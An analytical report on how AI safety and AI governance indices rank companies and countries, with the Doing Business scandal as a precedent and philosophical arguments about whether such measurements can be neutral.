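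Reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two latest editions, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. In that time Anthropic had added a compliance framework, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some outside review, and Meta had added loss of control to its list of risks. These additions seem to have raised the grades more than the withdrawn promises lowered them. Mistral and DeepSeek had never promised to pause, so they had no such promise to withdraw, but they got no benefit from this.

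A company's positions on legislation affect its information sharing grade. An A in this domain goes only to a company that makes detailed disclosures and "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards". A company that disclosed everything but opposed a badly drafted bill would apparently not get an A.

The reason for counting lobbying is that a company can do more harm by weakening a law that binds everyone than by writing a poor policy for itself. Anthropic gained credit for endorsing SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. Google and Meta belong to a trade association that opposed SB 315, while OpenAI endorsed it after opposing an earlier California bill. The objection is that people who care about safety disagree about particular bills. OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer, and that argument may be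 self-serving but is not absurd.

Here too the comments are harsher than the grades. One reviewer called Google DeepMind "largely uncooperative on policy", but its grade for information sharing rose from C to B-.

Two of the ten indicators in this domain concern the institute itself. They record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. With equal weights, the two indicators would make up 3.3% of the total score. Z.ai answered the survey and is the only company whose chief executive signed the statement, yet its grade for the domain fell from C- to D, so reviewers probably gave both indicators little weight. Still, as with the treaty in the AI and Democratic Values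 Index, the publisher has made agreement with its own campaign a criterion.

### Other scorecards, other orders

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only companies' published frameworks and treats AI risk much as engineers treat the risk of an industrial accident. It asks how a company identifies risks, sets measurable limits, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute borrowed these four headings for its safety frameworks domain but left the grading to its own panel.

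The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led from Stanford University, instead uses 100 indicators to measure what a company discloses about the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. A company can score well by describing poor practices in full. The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40 in the next, according to a Fudan University commentary on Stanford's annual AI report. New indicators and several low-scoring newcomers account for some of the drop. Mistral fell from 55 to 18 and Meta from 60 to 31.

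Positions in this table count only the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, with scores in brackets:

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Transparency index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.66) | 1 (35%) | 1 (46) |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.28) | 2 (33%) | 3 (35) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (2.01) | 4 (20%) | 2 (41) |
| Meta | 4 (1.32) | 3 (22%) | 5 (31) |
| Z.ai | 5 (0.88) | not rated | not rated |
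| Alibaba Cloud | 6 (0.87) | not rated | 6 (26) |
| xAI | 7 (0.65) | 5 (18%) | 8 (14) |
| DeepSeek | 8 (0.47) | not rated | 4 (32) |
| Mistral | 9 (0.33) | not rated | 7 (18) |

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so its column shows an earlier state of the frameworks. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, another scorecard on catastrophic risk, has not changed since September 2025.

Anthropic comes first in all three columns, and xAI comes last among the five companies that all three cover. DeepSeek's position changes the most because it publishes its models and detailed papers on how it trained them, which the transparency index rewards, but has no safety framework, whistleblowing policy or published tests for dangerous abilities. Someone who thinks outside scrutiny is the best safeguard would rank it near Meta, while someone who fears misuse of freely available models would put it near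 the bottom. Meta's small lead over Google DeepMind at SaferAI is probably due in part to its outcome-based thresholds, which the institute's Winter 2025 panel also noted as a strength. Google DeepMind is ahead in the AI Safety Index because it also gets credit for research and testing.

IBM has the highest score in the transparency index, 95 points, but it isn't in the AI Safety Index, which includes only companies at or near the frontier of capability. A customer choosing a supplier might care more about IBM's record than about that of any of the nine companies the AI Safety Index covers.

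Graders can differ in severity even when they use the same headings. Anthropic received a B- for safety frameworks, about two thirds of the way to an A, while SaferAI gave the company's framework 35%. The documents changed between the two assessments, and a letter grade is not a percentage, but the gap is too wide to treat either figure as an objective measure of the framework's quality.

### First place and "not a safe AI company"

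On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. They complain that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and they cite its withdrawal of the promise to pause. The Center also supplies some of the benchmarks on which Anthropic did well in the AI Safety Index.

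Separating relative from absolute judgements resolves much of the apparent conflict. Anthropic came first of nine companies, but with a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety. In that category, according to the institute, even the three strongest companies have "no explicit safety strategy". The panel's grades do not imply that Anthropic is safe, though newspapers and investors may read first place that way.

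A real disagreement remains over whether taking part in the race should itself count. Reviewers did object to it in their comments, and the institute's evidence file calls Anthropic "arguably" the leading driver of the race to superintelligence. But the indicators mostly cover practices, such as testing, disclosure and governance. A simple model shows why the two can point in opposite directions:

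risk a company adds = danger of what it builds × share of that danger its safeguards leave

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading company's systems would pose 100 units of risk without safeguards, and its safeguards remove 60% of that. A weaker rival's systems would pose 20 units, and its safeguards remove 10%. The leader then adds 40 units of risk and the rival adds 18. A scorecard of safety practices would rank the leader first, although it adds more than twice as much risk and would rank last on that measure.

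Anthropic's defenders would say that the model leaves out what happens if the leader withdraws. If a less careful company took its place, with the same danger of 100 but safeguards that left 90% of it, the risk would more than double, to 90. Critics reply that a strong, safety-minded competitor makes everyone else go faster, so the danger would have taken longer to reach 100 without it. No public evidence shows which effect is larger. An index can't score participation fairly without knowing this, which is a decent reason to leave it out, but leaving it out doesn't settle the question.

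### The publisher as campaigner

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement against Anthropic, the company his institute's index ranks first. This suggests that he doesn't use the index to promote Anthropic and that he expects people to understand its ranking as a relative judgement.

The institute takes a side in the debate over AI regulation. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation, and it organised the superintelligence statement that the index now uses as an indicator. The press release for the Winter 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), quotes Tegmark's complaint that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards. The institute replies that independent experts do the grading, and that it chose them for their expertise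 and lack of conflicts of interest.

The reply addresses the suspicion that the institute sets the grades to suit its campaigns. It is a weaker defence of the steps before grading, because the institute chooses the indicators, gathers the evidence and picks the panel. A reviewer can also take a side without having financial ties to a company. Axios points out that several reviewers share the institute's concern about advanced AI. David Krueger, one of them, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, and support for the bill is part of the evidence on lobbying.

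As with the Chinese country indices, the makers' interests are a reason to examine particular choices closely but not enough to dismiss the result. Anthropic's lead over the other eight companies does not depend on one publisher, since it also scores higher than any of them that SaferAI or the Stanford-led team rated. The panel's outlook probably affects the level of the grades more than their order. Reviewers who thought the loss of human control very unlikely might have given the same three companies Bs, in the same order, and there would have been no headline about an industry that cannot do better than a C+. The institute could let readers check this by publishing each reviewer's grades without names.

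## What governments and companies do with rankings

Publishers of rankings usually want governments and companies to act on them. The Future of Life Institute says it grades AI companies to put pressure on them. If the pressure works, governments and companies start doing what earns points, so the value choices in an index affect their behavior as well as their rank.

### Reactivity

Sociologists call it reactivity when people change what they do because someone is measuring them. For the best-known account, *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, staff and professors at American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year.

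Part of the effect was self-fulfilling. Opinions about a school's reputation made up 40% of its score, but the academics, lawyers and judges who gave them knew little about most schools and tended to rely on earlier rankings. A school that slipped one year therefore had a harder time recovering the next. The ranking also reduced differences in kind, such as one school's commitment to poor local students and another's strength in tax law, to differences in a single score.

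Schools moved money and effort toward what the ranking measured. Some shifted scholarships from students in need to applicants with high test scores. Others steered applicants with low scores into part-time courses, whose students the magazine did not count at the time. Others gave their jobless graduates temporary work to raise the employment figure.

A response to a ranking can be improvement, display or manipulation. A law school improves if it teaches better and more of its graduates pass the bar exam. Moving weak applicants to a part-time course is display, because it changes the published figure without changing the school. Manipulation means falsifying the figure. Villanova University's law school admitted in 2011 that its staff had falsified admissions data. It may take years to tell whether a new AI strategy is improvement or display, because that depends on whether the government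 funds it or abandons it.

Whether a change counts as an improvement also depends on the index's assumptions. Moving scholarships from need to test scores improves a school only to someone who ranks test scores above need. Such assumptions can become policy. Suppose an index gives points for lower company taxes because its makers think they are better, and a finance minister cuts the tax to reach a target rank. Parliament can then debate the country's competitiveness without anyone having to defend the view that lower company taxes are better.

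In *Global indicators and AI policy* (2023), political scientist Tero Erkkilä examined seven indices, including those of Oxford Insights and Tortoise. He found that the AI rankings took most of their data from older measures of competitiveness, innovation and human capital, and so carried over the older advice to compete for talent and stay open to business. Erkkilä argues that this crowds out other options, such as regulating AI on ethical grounds. He studied the indices and their accompanying reports, but not what governments did after reading them. His data also predate GIRAI, which scores many of the things he found missing.

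### What governments have done with AI rankings

Levy Yeyati quotes Saudi Arabia's national strategy for data and AI as aiming for the "top 15 countries globally in AI" and the "top 10 in the Open Data Index". He dates the strategy to 2024, but the Saudi data authority launched it in October 2020. The AI target, as he quotes it, doesn't specify an index, and the choice matters because GIRAI ranks the country 67th.

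Other governments have publicised their results. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Rises 14 Places in the Global AI Ranking*, on a Ukrainian government site, presents the country's rise in the Oxford index alongside a national goal of reaching the world's top three in AI implementation by 2030. Kazakhstan's AI ministry highlighted the country's rise from 76th to 60th, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness*. The ministry also named areas that still needed work, including start-ups and companies' access to data.

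Cambodia comes closest to linking a project to a rank. *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (Chea, 2026) reports that the country's telecommunications ministry welcomed a rise from 145th to 118th as proof that Cambodia was "moving in the right direction". The ministry added that Cambodia would rank higher once it launched a national data centre and a language model for Khmer. It did not say that it was building them to raise the country's rank, and a country might want both for other reasons.

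These announcements show that ministries watch the index, use good results as publicity, and treat a higher rank as progress, even though Oxford Insights had changed its framework that year. They don't show that any government spent money or passed a law because of a ranking.

Levy Yeyati claims that governments "invest for the index" rather than for their citizens. Some of his examples don't fit the dates. He says the European Union's good results in the IMF's index and in AGILE reinforced its ambition to regulate AI for the world, but the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and both indices first appeared in 2024. He also says the United Arab Emirates set up AI ministries partly to rise in innovation rankings. It appointed its first AI minister in October 2017, when Tortoise's ranking did not exist and Oxford's covered only OECD members. A wish to do well in general innovation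 rankings may still have played a part.

Brazil and Chile are also evidence against his argument. By his own account, both invested in ethics and rights frameworks that did little for their ranks in the indices that get the most attention, so they evidently had other reasons for investing.

In the 2024 Oxford index, publishing a strategy could by itself lift a country many places. Writing a strategy costs far less than building a data centre, so a minister who cared only about rank would write the strategy first.

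Neither Levy Yeyati nor Erkkilä tests whether a ranking changed a budget or a law. One could test this using Oxford's change of framework. If governments invest to raise their rank, those with official rank targets should have moved towards the newly scored items after 2025 more than those without. Counting new laws would not be enough, because most of the enforceable rules that countries gained between GIRAI's two editions came from the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed three years before GIRAI existed.

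### The Doing Business precedent

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report provides much better evidence of how governments react. Its 17 editions, dated 2004 to 2020, ranked up to about 190 economies on the rules facing small and medium-sized domestic firms, such as how long it takes to register a company. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, estimated that *Doing Business* informed 676 Bank projects worth $15.5 billion between the financial years 2010 and 2020.

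Governments set rank targets for the World Bank's Doing Business index, as Saudi Arabia later did for AI. In May 2012 President Putin ordered officials to raise Russia from 120th to 50th by 2015 and to 20th by 2018. Indonesia aimed for the top 40, and India and Morocco for the top 50. In Rwanda, a special unit planned reforms each year around the index's indicators.

The indicators had a built-in political assumption that regulation was a cost, so less of it was usually better. *Doing Business*, a 2021 review by the outside economists Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, traced this assumption to the original team's concern about overregulation in the former Soviet bloc. Sandefur and Wadhwa's *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* called it an "extreme libertarian stance" because the index counted what a tax or safety rule cost a firm but not how it helped anyone else.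 The Bank had softened the assumption by then, adding measures such as the quality of building inspections.

Labour rules caused the longest dispute. The "Employing Workers" indicator scored how easily a firm could hire, schedule and dismiss staff. Until the 2010 edition, a country could improve its score by cutting its minimum wage below $1.25 a day. The International Labour Organization, trade unions and several governments complained that the indicator covered only employers' costs, and the US Congress added pressure. The Bank then dropped it from the ranking and told staff not to base policy advice on it.

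There was some evidence for the assumption. Alfaro and colleagues cite many studies in which rigid labour rules reduced formal employment, though the results vary. One study found that minimum wages reduced employment in Colombia but not in Mexico, where the minimum was too low to matter. The reviewers wanted the Bank to keep publishing labour data but stop ranking countries on it.

Company tax remained in the ranking, but the Bank set a floor below which a lower rate no longer improved a country's score. This indicator is the most direct evidence that an assumption in an index can influence policy. Members of the Bank's board and the IMF's fiscal department told the reviewers that some countries had resisted sound technical advice because it conflicted with the index.

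### Chile's changing rank

Chile shows how much a new method can change a country's rank. Business Standard reported that Chile fell from 25th in 2006 to 49th in 2010 under Michelle Bachelet, a socialist, and recovered to 34th by 2014 under the conservative Sebastián Piñera. After Bachelet returned to office, Chile ranked 41st, 48th, 57th and 55th, according to BusinessLIVE (2018).

In January 2018 Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile in *The Wall Street Journal* and said that changes in method had given the wrong impression of its business climate. Bachelet called for an investigation. Days later Romer wrote that he had seen no sign of manipulation and had not meant to suggest any.

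Sandefur and Wadhwa recalculated the rankings from 2006 to 2018 using the same method and set of countries throughout, and concluded that Chile's large swings came from changes in method, not in its laws. They found much smaller discrepancies for most other countries and doubted that anyone had plotted against Bachelet. But they suspected that the team would have reconsidered its method if the same changes had moved Chile to first place.

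In Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018), Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had run the report, rejected the charge of bias. He accepted that new methods explained some of Chile's fall, but said that Chile had made only two reforms in four editions, while Mexico made eight and Colombia six. This doesn't fully answer Sandefur and Wadhwa, because reforms elsewhere would also have lowered Chile's rank in their recalculation.

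The Center for Global Development published a separate reply from the Bank alongside the criticism. In it, the Bank said it had changed the method on the advice of a 2013 review and after wide consultation. It also gave sound advice against comparing ranks from before and after the change, but presidents and newspapers compared them anyway.

### Altered data and the end of the report

In 2020 staff reported irregular data in two editions, and the Bank suspended publication. Its lawyers at the firm WilmerHale then reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, described what happened:

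| Country | Edition | What staff changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Three data points, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes | Score rose by nearly a point, and rank from 85th to 78th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | A legal rights score and the time needed to comply with a new tax | Moved ahead of Jordan as the most improved country |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | Tax compliance time, to match the Saudi change | Rank unchanged |
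| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Left out reforms on three topics | Score fell by nearly two points, and it dropped off the list of top improvers |

The Bank changed China's score while it was asking its member governments for more capital. Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank, and aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if Hong Kong's data were added. That would have raised China to 70th, but the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled it out for political reasons. Managers then looked for data points open to "reasonable question" that would raise China's score without changing other countries' scores. The three they chose returned China to its previous year's rank.

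No audit of weights would catch this kind of manipulation, because each change looked defensible on its own. For the legal rights score, the managers could point to experts who disagreed about a Chinese law.

Those accused disputed much of the account. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her. The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021, found no conclusive proof that she had acted improperly, and kept her in office. Kim said his staff might have taken his wish for information as an instruction, and the investigators found no evidence that he had directly ordered improper changes.

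Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who oversaw the 2020 edition, denied any part in revising the 2018 edition. Machen and colleagues did not believe him because emails and building access records contradicted his account. Djankov defended leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms because he suspected its government of influencing the people who supplied the data.

Machen and colleagues did not accuse Chinese or other government officials of misconduct. But the outside reviewers learned of "multiple cases" in which governments had pressed the lawyers and accountants who filled in the questionnaires, according to The Financial Express' *External review unearths deeper rot in World Bank Doing Business rankings*.

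The Bank was also under financial pressure because it sold advice on how to improve a country's score. Saudi Arabia had bought a good deal of advice from the Bank, and a higher rank would have made that advice look worth the price. Oxford Insights both ranks and advises governments, so it has a similar conflict of interest, though nothing suggests that it has altered a score for a client.

On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) announced that it would discontinue *Doing Business*. The Oakland Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the end of a "race to the bottom" on labour rights and environmental rules in its press release *A Landmark Victory* (2021). The data scandal ended the report, but an edition with honest data would still have rewarded low company taxes. Alfaro and colleagues connected the two problems, arguing that a single ranking invites such interference. The Bank's replacement,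 *Business Ready*, gives scores by topic and no overall ranking.

### What companies do with their grades

Companies can react to the AI Safety Index by answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, disputing the index or ignoring it. Axios reported that all the companies except Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral answered the survey for the July 2026 edition.

The five companies that answered also have the five highest scores. Answering may have raised their scores, because it gives reviewers more evidence to credit and the index counts a reply as a separate indicator. Companies with more to show are also probably more willing to answer. Z.ai, the lowest-scoring company that answered, is only just ahead of Alibaba, which did not answer.

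Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he said that more than half the companies now take part, while almost none were interested at first. Participation is a documented response to the survey, but a company can fill in a questionnaire without changing how it builds or tests anything.

The clearest policy changes since the first edition went against the institute's aims. The four top-ranked companies backed away from their promises to pause despite receiving poor grades for existential safety, though they might have backed away further without an index.

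Some changes went the other way, such as Meta's decision to add loss of control to the risks its framework covers. A grade might have prompted it, but so might the Californian and European laws that took effect around the same time. A company's own account of its reasons would be better evidence of an index's influence, as would a change that earns credit only in the index. The best example of such a change so far is answering the index's survey.

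### The case for pressure

Defenders of rankings say they make a dull subject newsworthy and give reformers inside a government something to show a reluctant minister. Evidence from Doing Business supports this. The Independent Evaluation Group counted 2,960 improvements to business rules across 184 economies after 2010. *The Power of Ranking* (2019), by Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, also found that governments responded to the public ranking and that some reorganised their bureaucracies around it.

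Some reforms went beyond what the index measured. Morocco set up a committee in 2010 to coordinate work on the indicators, and it later took on problems that the Bank did not score. The evaluators list Indonesia's 2020 omnibus law, which amended more than 70 other laws, as another example. Indonesian unions went on strike against that law, partly because it reduced severance pay. To them, the law would look like an extension of the index's assumption.

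It is less clear whether the reforms helped anyone. Morocco rose from 128th to 53rd in ten years while its growth and job creation slowed. Rwanda reached 4th in the world for access to credit, but in a 2019 survey only 12% of its firms had bank finance for investment. Russia climbed from 182nd to 26th on construction permits while some complaints in business surveys increased. The Independent Evaluation Group found that many apparent statistical links between the indicators and growth, jobs or investment disappeared once it controlled for other factors.

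Some individual reforms did better. The evaluators screened 9,221 studies, kept the 103 with sound methods, and found good support for a few of the ideas behind the index, such as the idea that cheaper registration leads more firms to register. They advised valuing rankings as motivation but not making a rank the official goal of a reform.

Pressure can also work on human rights. Since 2001 the US State Department has graded countries each year on how they deal with human trafficking. Kelley and Simmons reported in *Politics by Number* (2015) that governments became more likely to make trafficking a crime after receiving a poor grade. Shame was not the only pressure, since a country with the lowest grade can lose American aid. Here too, a government may pass a law without enforcing it.

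Germany's experience with PISA, the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, is more encouraging because both policies and pupils' results improved. The first results, published in 2001, put Germany below average and caused a national scandal. The authorities adopted common education standards, and the federal government spent €4 billion on all-day schools. Average reading scores rose from 484 in 2000 to 508 in 2012, but fell back to 480 by 2022. Nobody can be sure how much the reforms contributed to the rise.

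PISA measures what pupils can do and leaves governments to decide how to teach them, although the choice of skills to test still reflects a judgment about which ones matter. Doing Business awarded points for particular rules, so governments that responded to the pressure to rank higher also adopted the view of good policy built into the index. Most AI governance indices work like Doing Business. An index that measured how quickly people get mistaken automated decisions corrected would also put pressure on governments, but they couldn't raise their scores by publishing a strategy.

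## Whether an index can be neutral

Several philosophers of science would say that nobody can measure readiness, safety or good governance without making value judgments, and their reasons apply almost unchanged to AI indices. If they are right, publishers cannot avoid these disputes by measuring only facts.

### The argument against neutrality

Calling a country or company "ready", "safe" or "responsible" both describes and praises it, as calling a person "brave" does. Philosophers call these thick concepts. Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls findings about them mixed claims, meaning empirical claims in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a moral, political or similar judgment. One of her examples is that long commutes go with lower well-being. Researchers can measure commutes, but to measure well-being they must first decide whether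 it means good moods, satisfaction with one's life or functioning well. As Alexandrova and Fabian point out, value judgments therefore enter measurement, the part of research that looks most technical.

An index builder has to combine unlike goods, such as independent courts and fast networks, and any way of combining them determines how much of one makes up for a loss of another. In GIRAI, it takes six points on civil society to offset one point lost on government policy. Averaging the pillars equally also sets a ratio, since one point on any pillar then offsets one point lost on another.

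Measurement cannot determine the rate at which an index should trade one component against another. The most promising method would be to choose the weights that best predict some outcome, such as wages after AI arrives, but this requires first deciding that wages are what matters. Someone else might choose the weights that best predict how rarely automated decisions treat people unjustly. An index meant to serve both aims would need a rate between wages and unjust treatment, which measurement cannot determine either.

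Values also affect how people judge uncertain evidence. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more proof that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty. *Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000) applied this argument to decisions made during research, using studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours tends to favour protecting the public over sparing industry, and leaving them out does the opposite.

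GIRAI's researchers face the same choice when they have thin evidence that a police force has used AI for mass surveillance. They may shame an innocent government and lower its score by 4% if they count the case, or excuse a guilty one if they don't.

One reply to Rudner was that scientists need not accept hypotheses, since they can report probabilities and let others decide. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. The reply is weakest for rankings, because a list from 1 to 135 doesn't show probabilities.

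Whoever sets an index's weights also gains some power. *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance* (2012), by Kevin Davis, Benedict Kingsbury and Sally Engle Merry, argues that indicators often contain a theory of what a good society is, and can change who sets standards and who can contest them. In *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), Merry followed the people who built international measures of human trafficking and violence against women. Those with experience of earlier measures had the most say, and they relied on existing data. An index team can decide in a meeting to weight government policy six times as heavily as civil society, a choice a parliament would have to debate.

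### Narrow measures

Some quantities seem to escape the argument. Earthquake size is the example in Ohnesorge (2025), *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*. Early scales such as the ten-level Rossi-Forel scale ranked earthquakes by their effects in a particular place, up to general panic and great disaster, and residents sent in reports. In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale based on instrument readings. A later one, by Keiiti Aki, measures the event at its source:

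moment = rigidity of the rock × area of the fault that slipped × distance it slipped

Measurements of an earthquake's magnitude from different regions and instruments agree, and they don't depend on anyone's idea of a disaster. But seismologists got this precision by changing what "size" meant. The new number was little use for working out which areas were at risk, so in this century they revived the older kind of scale for that purpose.

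An index builder could make the same trade by replacing "AI readiness" with the computing power installed in each country. The figure would be fairly neutral, but a health minister would learn little from it about whether hospitals could use AI safely. It would still not be entirely neutral, because the builder would have to decide whether a data centre in Malaysia with an American owner counts for Malaysia or for the United States. Ohnesorge notes a similar choice with carbon emissions, where a country's total can include emissions from the goods it makes or from the goods it buys, and the choice affects whom governments blame.

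Most AI indices are closer to the Rossi-Forel scale than to Aki's. There was no reason to think the step from Rossi-Forel level III to level V was as large as the step from VII to IX, so subtracting one level from another made no sense. GIRAI's points for documents have the same weakness. A binding law earns 12 points for its type, a guideline 7 and a draft 1. On these points alone, a country with guidelines on two topics (14) outscores a country with a binding law on one and a draft on the other (13). If a guideline were worth 6, the order would reverse. Almost everyone would agree that a law ranks above a guideline and a guideline above a draft, but no fact about guidelines makes 7 the right number.

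In 1961, the philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested another way to stay neutral. Scientists should only estimate how closely something fits an ideal that someone else has supplied, and not appraise it, which would mean endorsing the ideal and judging by it. Following Nagel, GIRAI's team could write: "If responsible AI is what our 38 indicators measure, with these weights, China is 42nd." People who reject that definition of responsible AI could still accept the sentence.

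Alexandrova objects that someone must still choose which assumptions to put after the "if", and that such choices come up too often during the work for a philosopher to settle them at the start. GIRAI's scoring supports her objection, since someone had to decide that a workshop earns two points and that exempting the army brings a 10% deduction. Stating the "if" is still the most honest way to report a ranking, although it doesn't make the work behind the ranking neutral and newspapers would probably leave it out.

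### Shared standards

An index may not need to be free of values if nearly everyone shares the ones it uses. Alexandrova takes this idea seriously. The better measures of child well-being, for example, try to capture conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people, so they should hold up under any of the main theories of well-being. She calls this objectivity "on the cheap". An AI index could gain some of this objectivity by scoring how quickly officials correct mistaken automated decisions, since people who disagree about the role of the state can agree that nobody should have to pay a debt they don't owe.

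The agreement has to cover the measures as well as the principles. Adeleke and colleagues defend GIRAI's standard on the grounds that it is rooted in United Nations texts, and they include a table matching their indicators to UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics. The table lists no indicator for two of UNESCO's policy areas: health and social well-being, and development and international cooperation, which includes fair access to AI. The second is close to the theme of the Fudan index. Two teams could start from the same agreed text, choose different parts of it, and publish quite different rankings.

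### Orders that no weights can change

The need for an exchange rate disappears when one country or company is ahead on everything. Adeleke and colleagues call this absolute dominance. If X beats Y on every pillar, each term in

(weight₁ × X's lead on pillar₁) + (weight₂ × X's lead on pillar₂) + …

is zero or more, so X stays ahead whatever the weights.

In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than each of the other six companies in all six domains. No weighting of the domains could rank any of those six, which include Meta and Mistral, above any of the three. So the order of 18 of the 36 possible pairs of companies doesn't depend on how much existential safety matters compared with current harms.

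Pairs in which one member leads on every pillar are rarer when an index has more pillars. If pillar scores were unrelated, the chance of such a pair would be 2 × (1/2)ᵏ for k pillars, or 25% for three and about 3% for six. Real scores tend to rise together, so the true shares are higher.

Dominance also depends on which pillars an index includes. Adding a seventh domain to the AI Safety Index for how dangerous a company's systems are could leave none of the 18 pairs certain, because the three leaders build some of the most powerful systems. The weights within a pillar can also matter if changing them changes who leads on it. So this objection refutes the claim that every comparison needs an exchange rate, but the builder still chooses what to compare.

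### Value-laden but not arbitrary

Some indices are more arbitrary than others. Alexandrova offers a useful test of impartiality for mixed claims. Once researchers have made their value choices about measures and methods, no further political or moral preference should affect whether they accept the result.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report assumed that regulation is mostly a burden. That assumption was contestable, but a team could apply it impartially. Managers failed to do so when they searched for data points that would raise China's score. Someone who agreed entirely with the assumption would have as much reason to object to that search as someone who rejected it.

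Index builders can also make mistakes by their own standards. The Fudan team's confusion about untied aid is a mistake whether or not one shares the team's concern for poorer countries. An index can have accurate facts, indicators that fit its stated aim and a ranking that changes little under reasonable changes in the weights, and still rest on values that a reader rejects. That reader can still use it to learn how countries do by those values.

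### How three publishers declare their values

Since values are unavoidable, it matters whether readers can see them. Alexandrova distinguishes two dangers. Inattention is a failure to notice one's own value judgments, as when a British Treasury economist insisted that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means". Imposition is building in a view that the people being measured have good reason to reject. Hidden assumptions often result from inattention. Declaring an assumption would fix that, but the people being measured could still have good reason to reject it.

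Each of three prominent publishers has declared some assumptions and left others out of sight:

| Assumption | Stated? | Defended? | Visible to a reader of the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights: benefits should not come at the expense of rights and institutions | Yes | Briefly | Yes, in the same report |
| Oxford Insights: building AI is half of readiness | Not in the framework chapter | No | No |
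| GIRAI: human rights are the standard | Yes | Yes | In the method paper |
| GIRAI: government is the main driver of responsible AI | Yes | Partly | No, in a technical annex |
| Future of Life Institute: catastrophic risk deserves its own domain | Yes | Yes | Yes, beside the grades |
| Future of Life Institute: how much each piece of evidence counts | No | No | No |

Iida and colleagues call the Oxford framework "normative" but say they aim to be "agonistic", presumably meaning agnostic, about how governments apply it. They accept, for example, that one government may regulate AI by law and another through softer programmes, though they add that not everything is "fair game". The scores only partly reflect this flexibility. Switzerland's low mark for policy capacity suggests that it doesn't cover governments without a national AI plan. The statement is sincere but too general to show which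 assumptions affect the rankings.

GIRAI's team is more open about its human rights standard, which the method paper explains at length. The team also claims that government is the main driver, but gives no evidence for this. The claim appears in the annex, yet it affects countries' standings much more than that placement suggests, so this assumption is about half hidden.

The Future of Life Institute calls its index an "impartial" evaluation, then says in the same paragraph that it wants to pressure companies to meet higher standards. The two are compatible if "impartial" means only that the panel favours none of the nine companies. But a reader could easily and wrongly take it to mean that the institute has no view of its own about what safety is. The institute does print its six domains beside the overall grades, so anyone can see that existential safety is one of them. Of the three indices,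 this one has the most misleading label but shows its main value choice most openly.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to state the premises next to the ranking. *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023) lists common assumptions in AI policy with a counterpoint to each, and recommends asking whom an assumption serves. GIRAI's team could state its premises in two sentences: "We count government policy six times as heavily as civil society. If we counted all three pillars equally, South Africa would overtake Ethiopia." A publisher loses some authority by doing this, and newspapers can leave the statement out. Index builders also can't state premises they haven't noticed. Alexandrova cites indices of child well-being made from infant mortality, vaccination and school attendance, whose makers usually don't say what they think child well-being is.

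Publishing rank intervals has little downside beyond a less tidy headline. But the recalculations behind an interval all use the same indicators, so readers who assume the interval covers all the uncertainty may trust the ranking more than they should.

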